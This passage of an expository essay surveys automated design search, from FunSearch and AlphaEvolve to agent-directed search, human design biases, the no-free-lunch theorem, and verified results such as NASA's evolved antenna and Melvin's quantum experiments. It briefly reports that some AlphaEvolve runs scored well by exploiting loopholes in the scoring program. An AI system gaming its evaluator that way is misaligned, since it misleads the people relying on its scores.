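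Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore ran FunSearch on admissible sets. It found one with 12 coordinates that raised the bound slightly, to 2.2184. When they read the function, they saw that it treated the coordinates in four groups of three (the first, fifth and ninth; the second, sixth and tenth; and so on). They checked the set and confirmed that rotating the three entries within any group, independently of the other groups, leaves the set unchanged.

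The researchers had not asked for a symmetric set, but they then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. This made the design space much smaller and allowed them to tackle larger problems. A set with 15 coordinates raised the lower bound to about 2.2195, and a set of 237,984 vectors with 24 coordinates raised it to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, although the best upper bound was still 2.756.

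In the second stage, people learned something from the search and used it to narrow the next one. This would have been much harder if the search had produced a list of 237,984 vectors instead of a few lines of code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that searching over programs favours symmetric designs because they are shorter to describe, and that language models further bias the search towards code that looks as if a person wrote it. These biases help with highly structured problems like this one, but there is no reason to expect the same benefit where the best design is irregular.

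### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) expands almost every part of this loop. FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can revise whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language. The prompt contains past programs with their scores and can also include instructions or research papers. The model usually replies with edits to specific lines. The system runs small, quick tests first to remove weak candidates before the tests that need more compute. Its database combines islands with a version of MAP-Elites. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, partly because it uses stronger language models.

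AlphaEvolve can also evolve programs that themselves search for designs. It gives each program the best design found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it, then scores the program by the quality of the best design it finds. This addresses a weakness of program search, which is that one call to a language model takes far more computation than one small change to a design. With this method, a single call can produce a program that tries millions of designs. The programs that score best early in a run tend to make large changes, and later ones make fine adjustments, so several programs in turn often contribute to the final design. A design that is a local optimum for one program may not be one for the next, because the next may make different kinds of changes.

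Novikov and colleagues applied the system to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. To test the importance of evolution, the team compared the full system with a version that kept giving the model the same starting program. The full system did better on both tasks they tried.

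*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, including failures. AlphaEvolve did best when the score rose smoothly as a design improved. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch. Counting the pairs that touch would have given the search little guidance, since two cylinders that almost touch count the same as two far apart. A score based on the distances between them worked better and faster. Some runs scored well by exploiting loopholes in the scoring program. Runs using only the strongest language model could also do worse than runs that sometimes used a cheaper one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper model, though usually worse, added variety.

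Human advice greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. When asked to find small sets of points with a certain property in a q-by-q grid, it first found sets that left out only about q log q of the q² points. In a new run, the researchers told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, but not how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later the full number. Experts in a problem generally got much better results from the system than other users. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had spent the time to find, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

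Users still have to turn their aim into a program. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* asks users for working code that they want to perform better, along with ways to measure its performance. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions.

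The method has become cheap. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to fill grids with as many 1s as possible while avoiding any three rows and three columns that meet only in 1s. For three grid sizes they found a filling that matched the known upper limit, which settled the answer. An 11-by-21 grid, for example, can hold at most 116 ones. They also gave lower bounds for 41 more sizes, at a cost of about $15 to $30 per size. When they tested the search on seven sizes whose answers were already known, it reached the right number for only four, so some of the 41 new bounds are probably below the true maximum.

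### Letting the model direct the search

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, people set in advance the rule for choosing which past designs to show the model. Several systems from 2026 leave more of that choice to the model. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) gives control of the whole search to a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and use tools. It cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies at equal budgets, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems.

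AgentDiscover stores every idea and candidate in a database, with links that record which candidate came from which. The agent can query the database for the best candidate of each kind, as MAP-Elites would, for a promising branch that it has rarely tried, or make any other query. It runs experiments, writes its own tools and submits candidates to a separate server that scores them. When it stops making progress, it writes down what it has learned and ends the session. A new agent then starts with the same database but none of the earlier conversation.

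These restarts are meant to deal with a form of local optimum that older methods don't have. An agent tends to keep following its earlier reasoning, even after it has led to a dead end. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that restarting after more than five candidates without progress raised both the chance and the size of an improvement. A second agent can also read the records of past sessions and write advice for the next one. In 15 paired trials, new agents given such advice beat the previous best score within two candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without it.

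In one test, several systems used the same model to speed up a program for a simulated processor. After $25 of model use, AgentDiscover had cut the running time to 1,016 cycles. The best of the four other systems had reached only 1,098 cycles after $118. On tasks from seven past programming contests, AgentDiscover's programs would have finished first among the original human competitors. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run of each system, so small differences mean little. One of the other systems, CORAL, also lets agents direct the search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to more efficient use of memory and to the restarts. They have not analysed their agents' strategies, so it is unclear whether the agents invent new ones or choose better moments to use the classical ones.

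### Five methods on the same open problem

The newer methods don't always beat the old ones. The RadonBench study of October 2026 applied five methods to the 11-point problem from the previous section and to a version with 21 points in four dimensions. A set is valid if no way of splitting it into two groups produces a shared grid point. Valid sets of 10 and 20 points exist, but nobody knows whether valid sets of 11 and 21 do.

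Xu and colleagues used two classical methods and three that involve learning. PatternBoost trains a neural network on the best sets so far and uses it to suggest which points to add. A method based on the game-playing program AlphaZero adds points one at a time, guided by a neural network and a look-ahead search. The third uses OpenEvolve to evolve programs that propose whole sets.

| Method | Largest valid set (3D / 4D) | Fewest shared grid points at the target size (3D / 4D) |
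|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the last point | not applicable | 2 / 2 |
| Hill climbing | not applicable | 1 / 1 |
| PatternBoost | 10 / 20 | none of target size |
| AlphaZero-style search | 10 / 20 | 2 / 2 |
| Program evolution | not applicable | 1 / 1 |

No method reached zero. Hill climbing did as well as program evolution and better than the AlphaZero-style search, but this does not show that it is more efficient, because the methods had different amounts of computing time and searched different regions. Program evolution also made only 20 revisions in each dimension. It first produced a set with a single shared point at the seventh revision in three dimensions and at the eleventh in four.

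The hill climber's results are a clear case of local optima. It started from 1,000 different sets in each dimension and moved one point at a time, by at most one step in each direction, accepting only moves that reduced the number of shared points. In three dimensions, 990 of the starting sets improved, and the median number of shared points fell from 10 to 4. No run reached zero, though 27 ended with a single shared point. Valid sets may not exist at this size, or the path to one may pass through worse sets, which the climber's rule excluded. Xu and colleagues suggest moving several points together in future searches or accepting some changes that don't improve the score.

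## What human designers overlook and what machine searches assume

The hill climber in the 11-point problem could not reach any set that lay beyond a run of worse ones. Human designers also leave most of a design space unexplored, because they tend to consider designs that come to mind easily or are familiar. A program has no such habits, but whether it searches without preconceptions depends on what the habits do for people and what the program relies on instead.

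### Taking the first design that is good enough

Simon used the word **satisficing** for the way people usually choose when they cannot examine everything. They set a standard for what is good enough, consider options one at a time, and take the first that meets it. In his account, the standard rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

This saves a lot of work. Suppose one frame in a hundred is light enough for the firm with the water tank. An engineer who considered frames at random would look at about a hundred before accepting one, whether the design space held a thousand frames or a trillion. The accepted frame would represent at least 6.6 bits of search pressure, compared with 40 for the lightest of a trillion frames.

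The drawback is that people choose the first acceptable option, so the result depends largely on the order in which options come to mind, which is not random.

### Copied flaws and parts that nobody removes

In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith reported experiments in which engineering students worked on problems such as designing a cheap coffee cup that would not spill. Some students saw an example design with the problem and others did not. The two groups produced about as many designs, but students who had seen the example reused its features, including bad ones. The instructions for the cup ruled out straws, but the example had one, and straws appeared in the students' designs too. Jansson and Smith called this **design fixation**.

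People may also think of adding things more readily than removing them. Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) tested this in eight experiments, reported in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*. In one, people had to make a pattern of green squares on a grid symmetrical. They could remove one patch of green or add three matching patches. Of 94 participants, 73 added squares, 18 removed them and 3 kept the number the same, according to Science News Explores' *Most people will add something*.

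In another experiment, researchers offered 197 people at a university a dollar to steady a Lego roof, which rested on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar. Each added piece cost 10 cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the block so that the roof sat on the pillar. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports that 40 of 98 participants did so, compared with 60 of the other 99, who were told that removing pieces was free. The extra sentence did not change the prices, so it probably worked by bringing removal to mind. Participants also missed helpful removals more often when they had a second task to do, and less often when they had several tries.

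The materials may have exaggerated how often people overlook subtraction. *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* points out that a toy figure stood in front of the Lego tower and drew attention to a side where people could only add. The grids also began with more white squares than green, so even random clicking would have added green squares more often than it removed them. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, repeated both tasks with 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and 58 Swedish children, and varied the wording and the position of the tower. The adults showed no preference for adding on grids whose patterns did not suggest a larger shape. Few adults solved the Lego task only by removing pieces, and most of those who did were Swedish. People therefore seem to overlook subtraction in some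 settings but not in others.

### Forty novices with and without an optimiser

In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (2022), Chan, Dudley and colleagues compared people and a program on the same design problem. The task was to tune a virtual hand that can touch objects beyond the user's reach. Up to a distance D from the shoulder, the virtual hand moves with the real one. Beyond D, it runs ahead by k times the square of the extra distance. Two more settings control the strength of a vibration and how close to the target it starts. A good design lets the user touch targets quickly without overshooting.

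Twenty novices adjusted the four settings themselves, for up to an hour. Another twenty tested 40 designs chosen by **Bayesian optimisation**. This method fits a surrogate model to the results so far, then uses it to predict a score for every untried design and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks a design that is likely either to score well or to provide a lot of information. At the end, each participant chose three designs, and the researchers tested those again.

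| Average per person | Designers alone | With the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tried | 271 | 40 |
| Designs given a full test of 36 targets | 12.5 | 40 |
| Minutes spent | 51.8 | 78.0 |
| Overshoot of final designs | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Time to touch a target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms |

The difference in overshoot was statistically significant, but the difference in speed was not. Although the designers working alone tried nearly seven times as many designs, they covered less of the space. When Chan and colleagues divided the space into equal boxes, the optimiser's 40 designs fell in about 1.5 times as many boxes as the designers' did. Six of the people working alone described getting stuck near an early design. One was dissatisfied with the result but did not start again, because "that would be another long investment".

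The optimiser had advantages besides freedom from fixation. The optimiser group spent 50% longer on the task and ran three times as many full tests, so wider exploration may not fully explain its better accuracy. Some of that exploration also required no intelligence, because the first ten designs were random, and ten random points would land in seven or eight of 16 equal boxes on average.

The optimiser also couldn't use some of what people learned. One participant had worked out that the vibration should start closer to the target, but had no way to pass this on. People in this group reported less mental effort but also much less control over the design. The researchers had chosen the four settings and their ranges, so neither group could find a better technique that worked on a different principle.

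### Safety margins in a game of Diplomacy

A habit that narrows a search may have a good reason behind it. An engineer who always braces against wind, even when not told to, would never have submitted Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's unstable truss. Habits can also protect against bad luck, as an expert's account of playing against a program called Diplodocus illustrates.

Diplomacy is a board game in which players command European powers, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In 2022, Meta AI built Diplodocus for a version in which players may not talk. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related system, about its play. Germany normally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, which left its border with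 France weak. A French attack could have ruined it, but most French players did not attack because they saw no threat in German fleets. As England, Diplodocus once gave up its whole homeland, and with it the ability to build new units, but later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position.

Zijlstra says that experienced players learn to hold back, see who seems friendly and then commit, which gives more consistent results. Dharna and colleagues attribute the difference to Diplodocus having learned to maximise its average result, while people give extra weight to the worst case. Suppose a bold opening earns 10 points in 60 per cent of games and nothing in the rest, and a cautious one always earns 5. The bold opening has the better average, 6 against 5. But if a player must score at least 4 in each of three games to stay in a tournament, the cautious opening always succeeds and the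 bold one succeeds only 22 per cent of the time. An optimiser that maximises only the average will choose the bold opening even in the tournament.

The cautious habit isn't always right either. Zijlstra thinks experienced players, himself included, could probably raise their average by copying the German opening, but he finds it "uncomfortably committal". He has adopted a milder version, in which he responds to attack by heading for regions that are easy to defend instead of protecting his home territory. This helped him keep pace with Diplodocus for much of one tournament.

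### Designs that other people can check

In *Search versus design* (2020), Alex Flint defends human design for a different reason, which is that other people can understand the product. Flint describes engineers as alternating between construction, in which they put pieces together until something works, and factorisation, in which they reorganise the result into parts that can each be described briefly and accurately. Flint calls such a part an **abstraction layer**. A database is an example, because a programmer can use it knowing only that one command adds a row to a table and another returns it. A car is comprehensible because it consists of layers such as the engine, each made of smaller layers, and every step from the parts to the whole is small enough to check.

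Flint describes search as construction without factorisation, meaning that it builds things without organising them into parts people can understand. Ordinary scores do not reward clear organisation, and most programs that work are tangled, so a search will normally return a tangled one. If a neural network trained to sort lists of whole numbers passes every test, the user still has little reason to trust it with longer lists or larger numbers than those tested. A person can read a short sorting program and see why it works on every list. Flint argues that testing is enough for simple products, but that for something like an aircraft people also need to understand the parts.

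This argument correctly describes what happens by default, but there are exceptions. Nobody can read the 200-terabyte proof of the colouring theorem, but people have good reason to trust it because a separate program checked it. Such checking works when a formal statement captures the whole aim, which it doesn't for an aircraft. FunSearch favoured short programs, which pushed its results somewhat towards clarity, and mathematicians could read the code it returned. Flint hopes for searches that produce a design and its explanation together.

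A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that an AI system must somehow search through possible ideas to have any that its builders lack, so nobody can design everything in advance. Flint largely agreed and replied that people should design the overall architecture, which would probably use search inside it.

Human layers can also contain mistakes. Flint recorded one in notes kept during five hours of work on a small program. A web service returned an error code that by convention means "access forbidden", so Flint spent some time trying to fix the login. The service had actually returned the code because the requested project did not exist yet. Flint had assumed that an unfamiliar service used the code in the usual way, and discovered the mistake only by experimenting.

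### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 shows that a search designed to avoid every misleading habit by assuming nothing about where good designs lie would have no advantage over blind guessing.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (2003), state the conditions. There are finitely many designs and finitely many possible scores. The search learns about the problem only by scoring designs, and never scores the same design twice. Its performance depends only on the list of scores it obtains. Under these conditions, all searches perform equally well when one averages over every possible way of assigning scores to designs and counts each way equally. In symbols, for any searches a and b, any number of evaluations m, any performance measure c and any value k:

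Σ_f [c(Y(f, m, a)) = k] = Σ_f [c(Y(f, m, b)) = k]

Here f runs over all possible scoring functions, and Y(f, m, a) is the list of the first m scores that search a obtains on f. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 if not. The two searches therefore reach any given level of performance on the same number of functions.

If there are two designs, x and y, and each can score 0 or 1, there are four possible scoring functions. Search A tries x first and search B tries y first.

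| Function | Score of x | Score of y | Scores A obtains | Scores B obtains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The last two columns contain the same four lists in a different order. Each search finds a 1 on its first try for two of the four functions, and by its second try for three of them.

The same thing happens with more designs. After 999 scores, the functions that fit them still give every possible value to the next design equally often. The earlier scores therefore don't help predict the next one, and hill climbing does no better than a search that always moves towards worse designs. Igel and Toussaint also show that when n of N designs are best, finding one of them takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations on average. For the tank frame, with a single lightest design among 2^40, that is about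 550 billion.

The theorem doesn't apply to real problems because they don't include every function equally. If function 2 never occurs, search A finds a 1 on its first try for two of the three remaining functions, and search B for only one. In a sharper version of the theorem, all searches perform equally on a set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the designs always gives a function in the set. Without function 2 the set fails this test, since swapping the scores in function 3 produces function 2. Few sets pass it. With four designs and two possible scores, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions do.

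Engineering problems don't meet the condition because similar designs usually have similar scores. Adding a beam to the tank frame changes its weight only by the weight of that beam. Shuffling the weights among all trillion frames could make neighbouring frames differ by tonnes, which doesn't happen with real beams. Igel and Toussaint show that the condition fails whenever the difference in score between neighbouring designs has a limit smaller than the full range of scores.

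The theorem's other conditions often fail too. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem doesn't cover searches that revisit designs, and *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that almost no version of it holds when designs vary continuously. But where the theorem doesn't apply, it follows only that some search can do better than others, not which one. Hill climbing benefits from the assumption that good designs lie near other good designs, but the same assumption led robots into dead ends in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze.

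### Where search bias enters

A useful search must favour some designs, and most of these preferences come from ordinary decisions people make when setting up the program.

| Decision | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | one bit for each of 40 straight beams | rules out curved beams |
| Parts list | a fixed toolbox of optical components | allows only experiments built from those components |
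| Starting point | the full frame, with beams removed one by one | reaches heavy frames first |
| Mutation rule | flip one random bit | pulls the search towards frames with about 20 beams |
| Stopping rule | end a robot's trial when its torso drops | favours upright movement |

The mutation rule in the table pushes frames toward having 20 of the 40 possible beams, though it looks neutral. When a frame has 10 beams, three in four random flips add a beam, and when it has 30, three in four remove one. Selection for low weight therefore has to work against mutation once a frame has fewer than 20 beams.

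An encoding can make a design unlikely without ruling it out. Ismail (2001), in *Evolved Representation and Computational Creativity*, describes a pen that draws by moving one unit in any of four directions, with one letter for each direction. One shape made of four squares takes 14 letters, and there are 4^14, or about 268 million, strings of that length. If the alphabet gains two letters that each draw a whole square, the same shape takes only 5 letters, and there are 6^5, or 7,776, strings to search. All the old designs remain possible, but the program now reaches shapes made of squares much sooner. Ismail recommends using this effect deliberately. The user supplies examples, and a learning program adds letters for features that the examples share, which in effect gives the search a controlled form of fixation.

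Kazakçı (2014) argues in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence* that search and decision methods are limited because they start from a set of alternatives someone has already defined, whereas innovative design starts with none. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, imagined a human-powered flying machine centuries before anyone could build one. An encoding as broad as program code weakens this objection, because it can express kinds of design that its users never thought of. But people still choose what the evaluator measures, and that choice determines which of those designs the search keeps.

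A stopping rule can prevent a search from finding a whole family of designs, as Batra and colleagues discovered with a simulated humanoid robot. Their method, described in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), looks for many different ways of moving instead of only the fastest, and distinguishes them by how much each foot touches the ground. Trials usually end if the robot's torso falls below a certain height. This saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because a robot that walks well and then thrashes about on the floor would otherwise get a poor score for its good steps.

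Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they had thought it impossible for the robot to move with its feet almost never touching the ground. When they removed the height limit, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and barely touching the ground with either foot. This is a discovery if the aim is to catalogue possible movements, but if the aim is a robot that walks, it is an exploit that the height limit had been preventing.

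Rules like this are easy to forget when describing a result. *Learning Humanoid Robot Running Skills through Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) presents a method that learns to run "without prior knowledge", but it reports that training was very sensitive to the minimum torso height, which the researchers had set. With a minimum of 0.27 metres, the robot ran fast but not fully upright, so they repeated the training with 0.33 metres.

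### Human habits in language models

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model replaces the mutation rule. Such models learn from human writing, so they can bring human habits back into the search.

Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies*, tested whether people and two OpenAI models neglect subtraction. The tasks were to make grid patterns symmetrical and to revise summaries, and the researchers recorded whether each answer had more or fewer filled squares or words than the original. The first study compared 588 people with 680 answers from GPT-4, and the second compared 751 people with 1,080 answers from GPT-4o. People and models both added more often than they removed, and this tendency was stronger in the models.

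When removing took fewer steps than adding, people sensibly added less often, but GPT-4 added more often. GPT-4o behaved like people on the summaries, but on the grids its choices did not depend on which method was shorter. Both models are old, so newer ones may differ. Language is a likely source of the habit of adding. Uhler and colleagues cite evidence that words such as "add" and "more" are more common in English than "subtract" and "less", and that an earlier model, GPT-3, was more likely to predict "adding" than "removing" after verbs of change.

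That study did not test changes to code or engineering designs. If the same habit exists in those areas, programs in an evolutionary search would tend to grow longer unless the search also favoured short ones, as FunSearch does.

Models may also propose too narrow a range of ideas. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers fell into two groups, comparing time to a river or to a weaver. A search that uses several models may therefore get less variety than one would expect from the number of models. Mixing strong and weak models may restore some variety, as Georgiev and colleagues suggest for AlphaEvolve.

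Such systems can still find new things. FunSearch beat the cap set record partly because its model wrote the kind of code people write. Diplodocus started from a good deal of human knowledge of Diplomacy and still arrived at openings that experts avoid. Habits make some candidates rarer, but enough samples or a strong enough reward can overcome that.

### What "without preconceived bias" can mean

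Every search makes assumptions. Even plain enumeration depends on a way to encode designs and a way to score them, and a faster method needs further assumptions that suit the problem.

An ordinary search program rejects a candidate for looking strange, differing from a familiar example or leaving no safety margin only if someone has built that preference into the set-up. Engineers can inspect the set-up and change it, as Batra and colleagues did when they deleted the height limit. People find it harder to inspect and change their own habits, because they can't list the ideas that never occurred to them.

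Even so, an engineer has to suspect a rule before testing what happens without it, and the height limit had seemed like a harmless way to save time. A language model is even harder to inspect, because its preferences lie in billions of learned numbers, with no single line to delete.

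## Unexpected designs that passed independent tests

When a search returns a strange design with a high score, the design may be a real improvement, or the score may be wrong. Finding out takes a test that played no part in the search, such as measurements on a working copy, a match against strong opponents or a check of a mathematical proof. Most of the designs below surprised experts and then passed such a test. People now understand some of them very well and others hardly at all.

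### A bent-wire antenna for NASA

In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), three satellites, each about half a metre across, to study the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each carried two antennas. One was a conventional design with four wires wound into a helix. The other was designed by a genetic algorithm and looked like a badly bent paper clip. According to *Evolved Antenna*, a page on the mission's website, most human designers would never think of such a shape.

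*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the antenna's requirements. It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. At every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from the satellite's axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions. It also had to work at two frequencies, 7.2 and 8.5 gigahertz, with little of the signal reflecting back along the feed wire. It is hard for one antenna to cover both such a wide range of angles and such a wide range of frequencies.

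The encoding was a short drawing program. One command added a straight wire of a given length and thickness, and three others turned the drawing direction, each about a different axis. The commands formed a tree, so an arm could branch. The genetic algorithm evolved one arm, and the program then added three copies of it at right angles. Every antenna in this design space therefore had four identical arms, a restriction the researchers chose from past experience with wire antennas.

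A simulator scored each antenna by multiplying penalties for reflected signal, for weak signal at the required angles, and for the number of angles where the signal fell below the minimum. To save time, the simulator treated the top of the satellite as an infinite metal plate, and the researchers later checked promising designs on a plate of the right size and shape. To find an antenna that would still work if the builders made small mistakes, the program simulated each candidate several times, with small random errors in its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had protected their trusses in much the same way against forces they had not listed.

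Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna and measured it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. Its coverage met the requirement, but the reflected signal was slightly above the limit, which they blamed on a mismatch in the test equipment. The evolved drawing program sometimes used a dozen turns in a row to set the angle between two wires, although two are enough.

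NASA then changed the launch vehicle, which put the satellites in a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed some signal within 40 degrees of the axis. The signals from four identical arms cancel out along the axis, so more searching in the same design space would not have helped. The team switched to a single arm, as Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe. The team also ruled out branches, which had been hard to build precisely, and added a penalty for uneven coverage, since the satellites spin about 40 times a minute. Within a month they had a new antenna, and it passed the chamber test.

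They also mounted different pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite and measured the efficiency of each pair.

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

The satellites flew with one of each. The published plot for the mixed pair labels its evolved antenna ST5-104.33, but the one that flew was ST5-33-142-7, so these efficiencies may be for a closely related design rather than the flight antenna.

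The human designers did better than the table suggests. In their 2004 award entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that the contractor's helix failed the mission requirements and the evolved antenna met them. This was true of the strict requirements, but the mission managers had also issued a "desired" pattern, with a stronger signal at angles far from the axis, and were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to it. The contractor, a laboratory at New Mexico State University, designed the helix for that pattern, so the two teams were partly working towards different proxies. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) give a fairer summary in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, where they describe their first designs as comparable in performance to the helix.

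The labour saved depends on whether one counts the time spent developing the software. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the helix about five. But NASA's scientists had spent two years developing the software, according to an agency release carried by SpaceNews. With it, 120 personal computers could examine millions of designs in about ten hours. Bruce Blevins, who worked at the contractor's laboratory, told NASA that an experienced designer would need 12 years of full-time work to examine 100,000 designs.

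Three copies of the evolved antenna flew from 22 March to 30 June 2006 and were the first evolved hardware in space. Victor Sank, who led communications for the mission, said he would have specified evolved antennas in all six positions if he had known about them earlier. His remark appears in an announcement by Linden's company in Microwave Journal, so it is partly advertising, but Sank was the customer. NASA approved the antenna based on its measurements, without requiring anyone to explain why each bend was where it was.

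### Ten dimensions where Krenn expected nine

In quantum optics, a surprising search result led to a new principle that people could use without the program. The physicist Mario Krenn was looking for ways to produce complicated forms of entanglement, in which measurements on several particles of light (photons) are linked more closely than classical physics allows. In Krenn's colour analogy for the dimension of entanglement, the photons in a two-dimensional pair are both red or both green, and a three-dimensional pair adds the possibility that both are blue. Instead of colour, his experiments used the twist of a light beam (its orbital angular momentum), which can take many values.

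Quantum experiments with photons are hard to design by intuition, because even a few optical parts can combine in ways that are difficult to follow. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes a program called Melvin that designs them by trial. Melvin takes laboratory parts, such as mirrors, beam splitters, prisms and holograms, and places them at random in the paths of photons from two crystals, each of which can emit entangled pairs. It then uses algebra to calculate the resulting quantum state exactly, and keeps the set-up if all the photons are entangled in the required way.

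Out of about 10^15 possible set-ups, Melvin took roughly 150 hours on a laptop to find 51 that produced different kinds of entanglement. Some of its methods were improvised. For example, the toolbox had no filter for dimming a beam, so Melvin used a beam splitter to throw away half the light.

Melvin could also add a successful set-up to its toolbox and use it later as a single part. In a second task, it searched for set-ups that move a photon through a cycle of states and back to the first. With the growing toolbox, Melvin found a three-step cycle in 90 minutes on average and an eight-step cycle in three and a half hours, whereas without it, Melvin found neither in 250 hours.

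The biggest surprise came from the entanglement search in March 2014. Krenn had allowed two crystals, each producing a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Any of the three possibilities for one pair could combine with any of the three for the other, so he assumed the limit was nine dimensions. After a week, Melvin had found a state in which one photon was entangled with the others in ten dimensions.

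Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that it took him several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to understand what had happened. His limit assumed that each crystal would emit one pair. But both pairs can also come from the same crystal, and Melvin's set-up created a superposition of the first crystal producing all four photons and the second producing all four. Because the paths overlapped, it was impossible to tell from the photons which crystal had produced them, and this gave them an extra way to be entangled. Krenn's simulator modelled the physics correctly and did not include his assumption of one pair per crystal.

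The physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar arrangement in a famous 1991 experiment that Krenn did not know about, but nobody had connected the arrangement with producing entanglement. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) turned it into a general method.

1. Two crystals stand in a row, and a weak laser makes one or the other emit a pair of photons. Neither crystal produces entangled pairs by itself.
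2. Photons from the first crystal pass through the second, so that pairs from both leave along exactly the same paths.
3. Between the crystals, a device adds one unit of twist to each photon from the first.
4. A pair that leaves the set-up therefore has twist 1, 1 if it came from the first crystal and 0, 0 if it came from the second. Since nothing else distinguishes the two cases, the pair is in a superposition of both, written (|0,0⟩ + |1,1⟩)/√2, and is entangled.

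Each additional crystal adds a dimension. Krenn says that none of the paper's authors invented its central idea and that they "just analysed what the computer has shown to us".

Kysela, Erhard and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity*, tested the method in the laboratory with two and three crystals. They measured how closely the photons matched the intended state, with 100 per cent being a perfect match. The two-dimensional states averaged 89.8 per cent, and the three-dimensional ones ranged from 84.8 to 90.3 per cent. They attribute the shortfall mainly to small misalignments and imperfect control of the twist. Because the match hardly worsened from two dimensions to three, they expect the method to work in more dimensions. The experiment confirms the principle but did not produce Melvin's ten-dimensional state.

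Experimenters have built other designs from the search, including one for a three-photon state in which all three photons have the value 0, all have 1 or all have 2. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020), in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, report that this took more than three years from the publication of the design. They also say that people could learn from Melvin's results because it builds set-ups from separate, familiar parts and the resulting states have only a few terms with simple probabilities. A physicist can therefore often work out the principle by hand.

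The analysis also revealed a link to graph theory that had little to do with the original task. When Krenn's team counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon sources, they got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked up these numbers in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found that, in graph theory, they count the ways to divide the matches of a round-robin tournament for two, four, six and eight teams into rounds in which every team plays once. The researchers can now translate a question about photons into one about networks, solve it there and translate the answer back.

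Such networks have since become one of the group's main tools for automated design. In *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted*, Arlt, Krenn and Gu (2025) used automated search to find ways of entangling photons at distant places without bringing them together. Earlier methods needed either a common source of photons, or existing entanglement between the places and a special joint measurement.

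### Detectors, chips and walking robots

Krenn later worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to sense the tiny stretching of space caused by events such as black hole collisions. Existing detectors are elaborate versions of a nineteenth-century instrument that sends light down two arms at right angles and compares the returning beams. The three physicists gave their program a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters with adjustable settings. Some settings effectively remove a part, so the program could change the whole layout gradually.

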